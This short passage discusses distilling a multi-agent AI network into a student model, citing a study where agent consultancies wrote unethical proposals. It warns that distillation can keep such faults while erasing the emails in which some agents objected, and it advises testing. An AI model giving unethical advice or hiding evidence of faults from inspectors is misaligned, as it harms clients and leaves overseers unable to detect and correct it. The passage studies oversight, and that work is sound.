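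Distillation could preserve a network's faults while removing the signs of them. A student model trained on proposals from the consultancies in Shen and colleagues' paper would probably learn to write similar ones. Tests could still reveal that its advice was unethical, but an inspector would no longer have the emails in which some agents objected. An owner who distils a network should therefore keep its records and test the student on the cases where the network's agents disagreed.

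Even if the student passed those tests, that would show little about the original network, because the student may behave differently from the network in situations that its training didn't cover. If the owner uses the student with other agents, they form a new network that needs its own tests.
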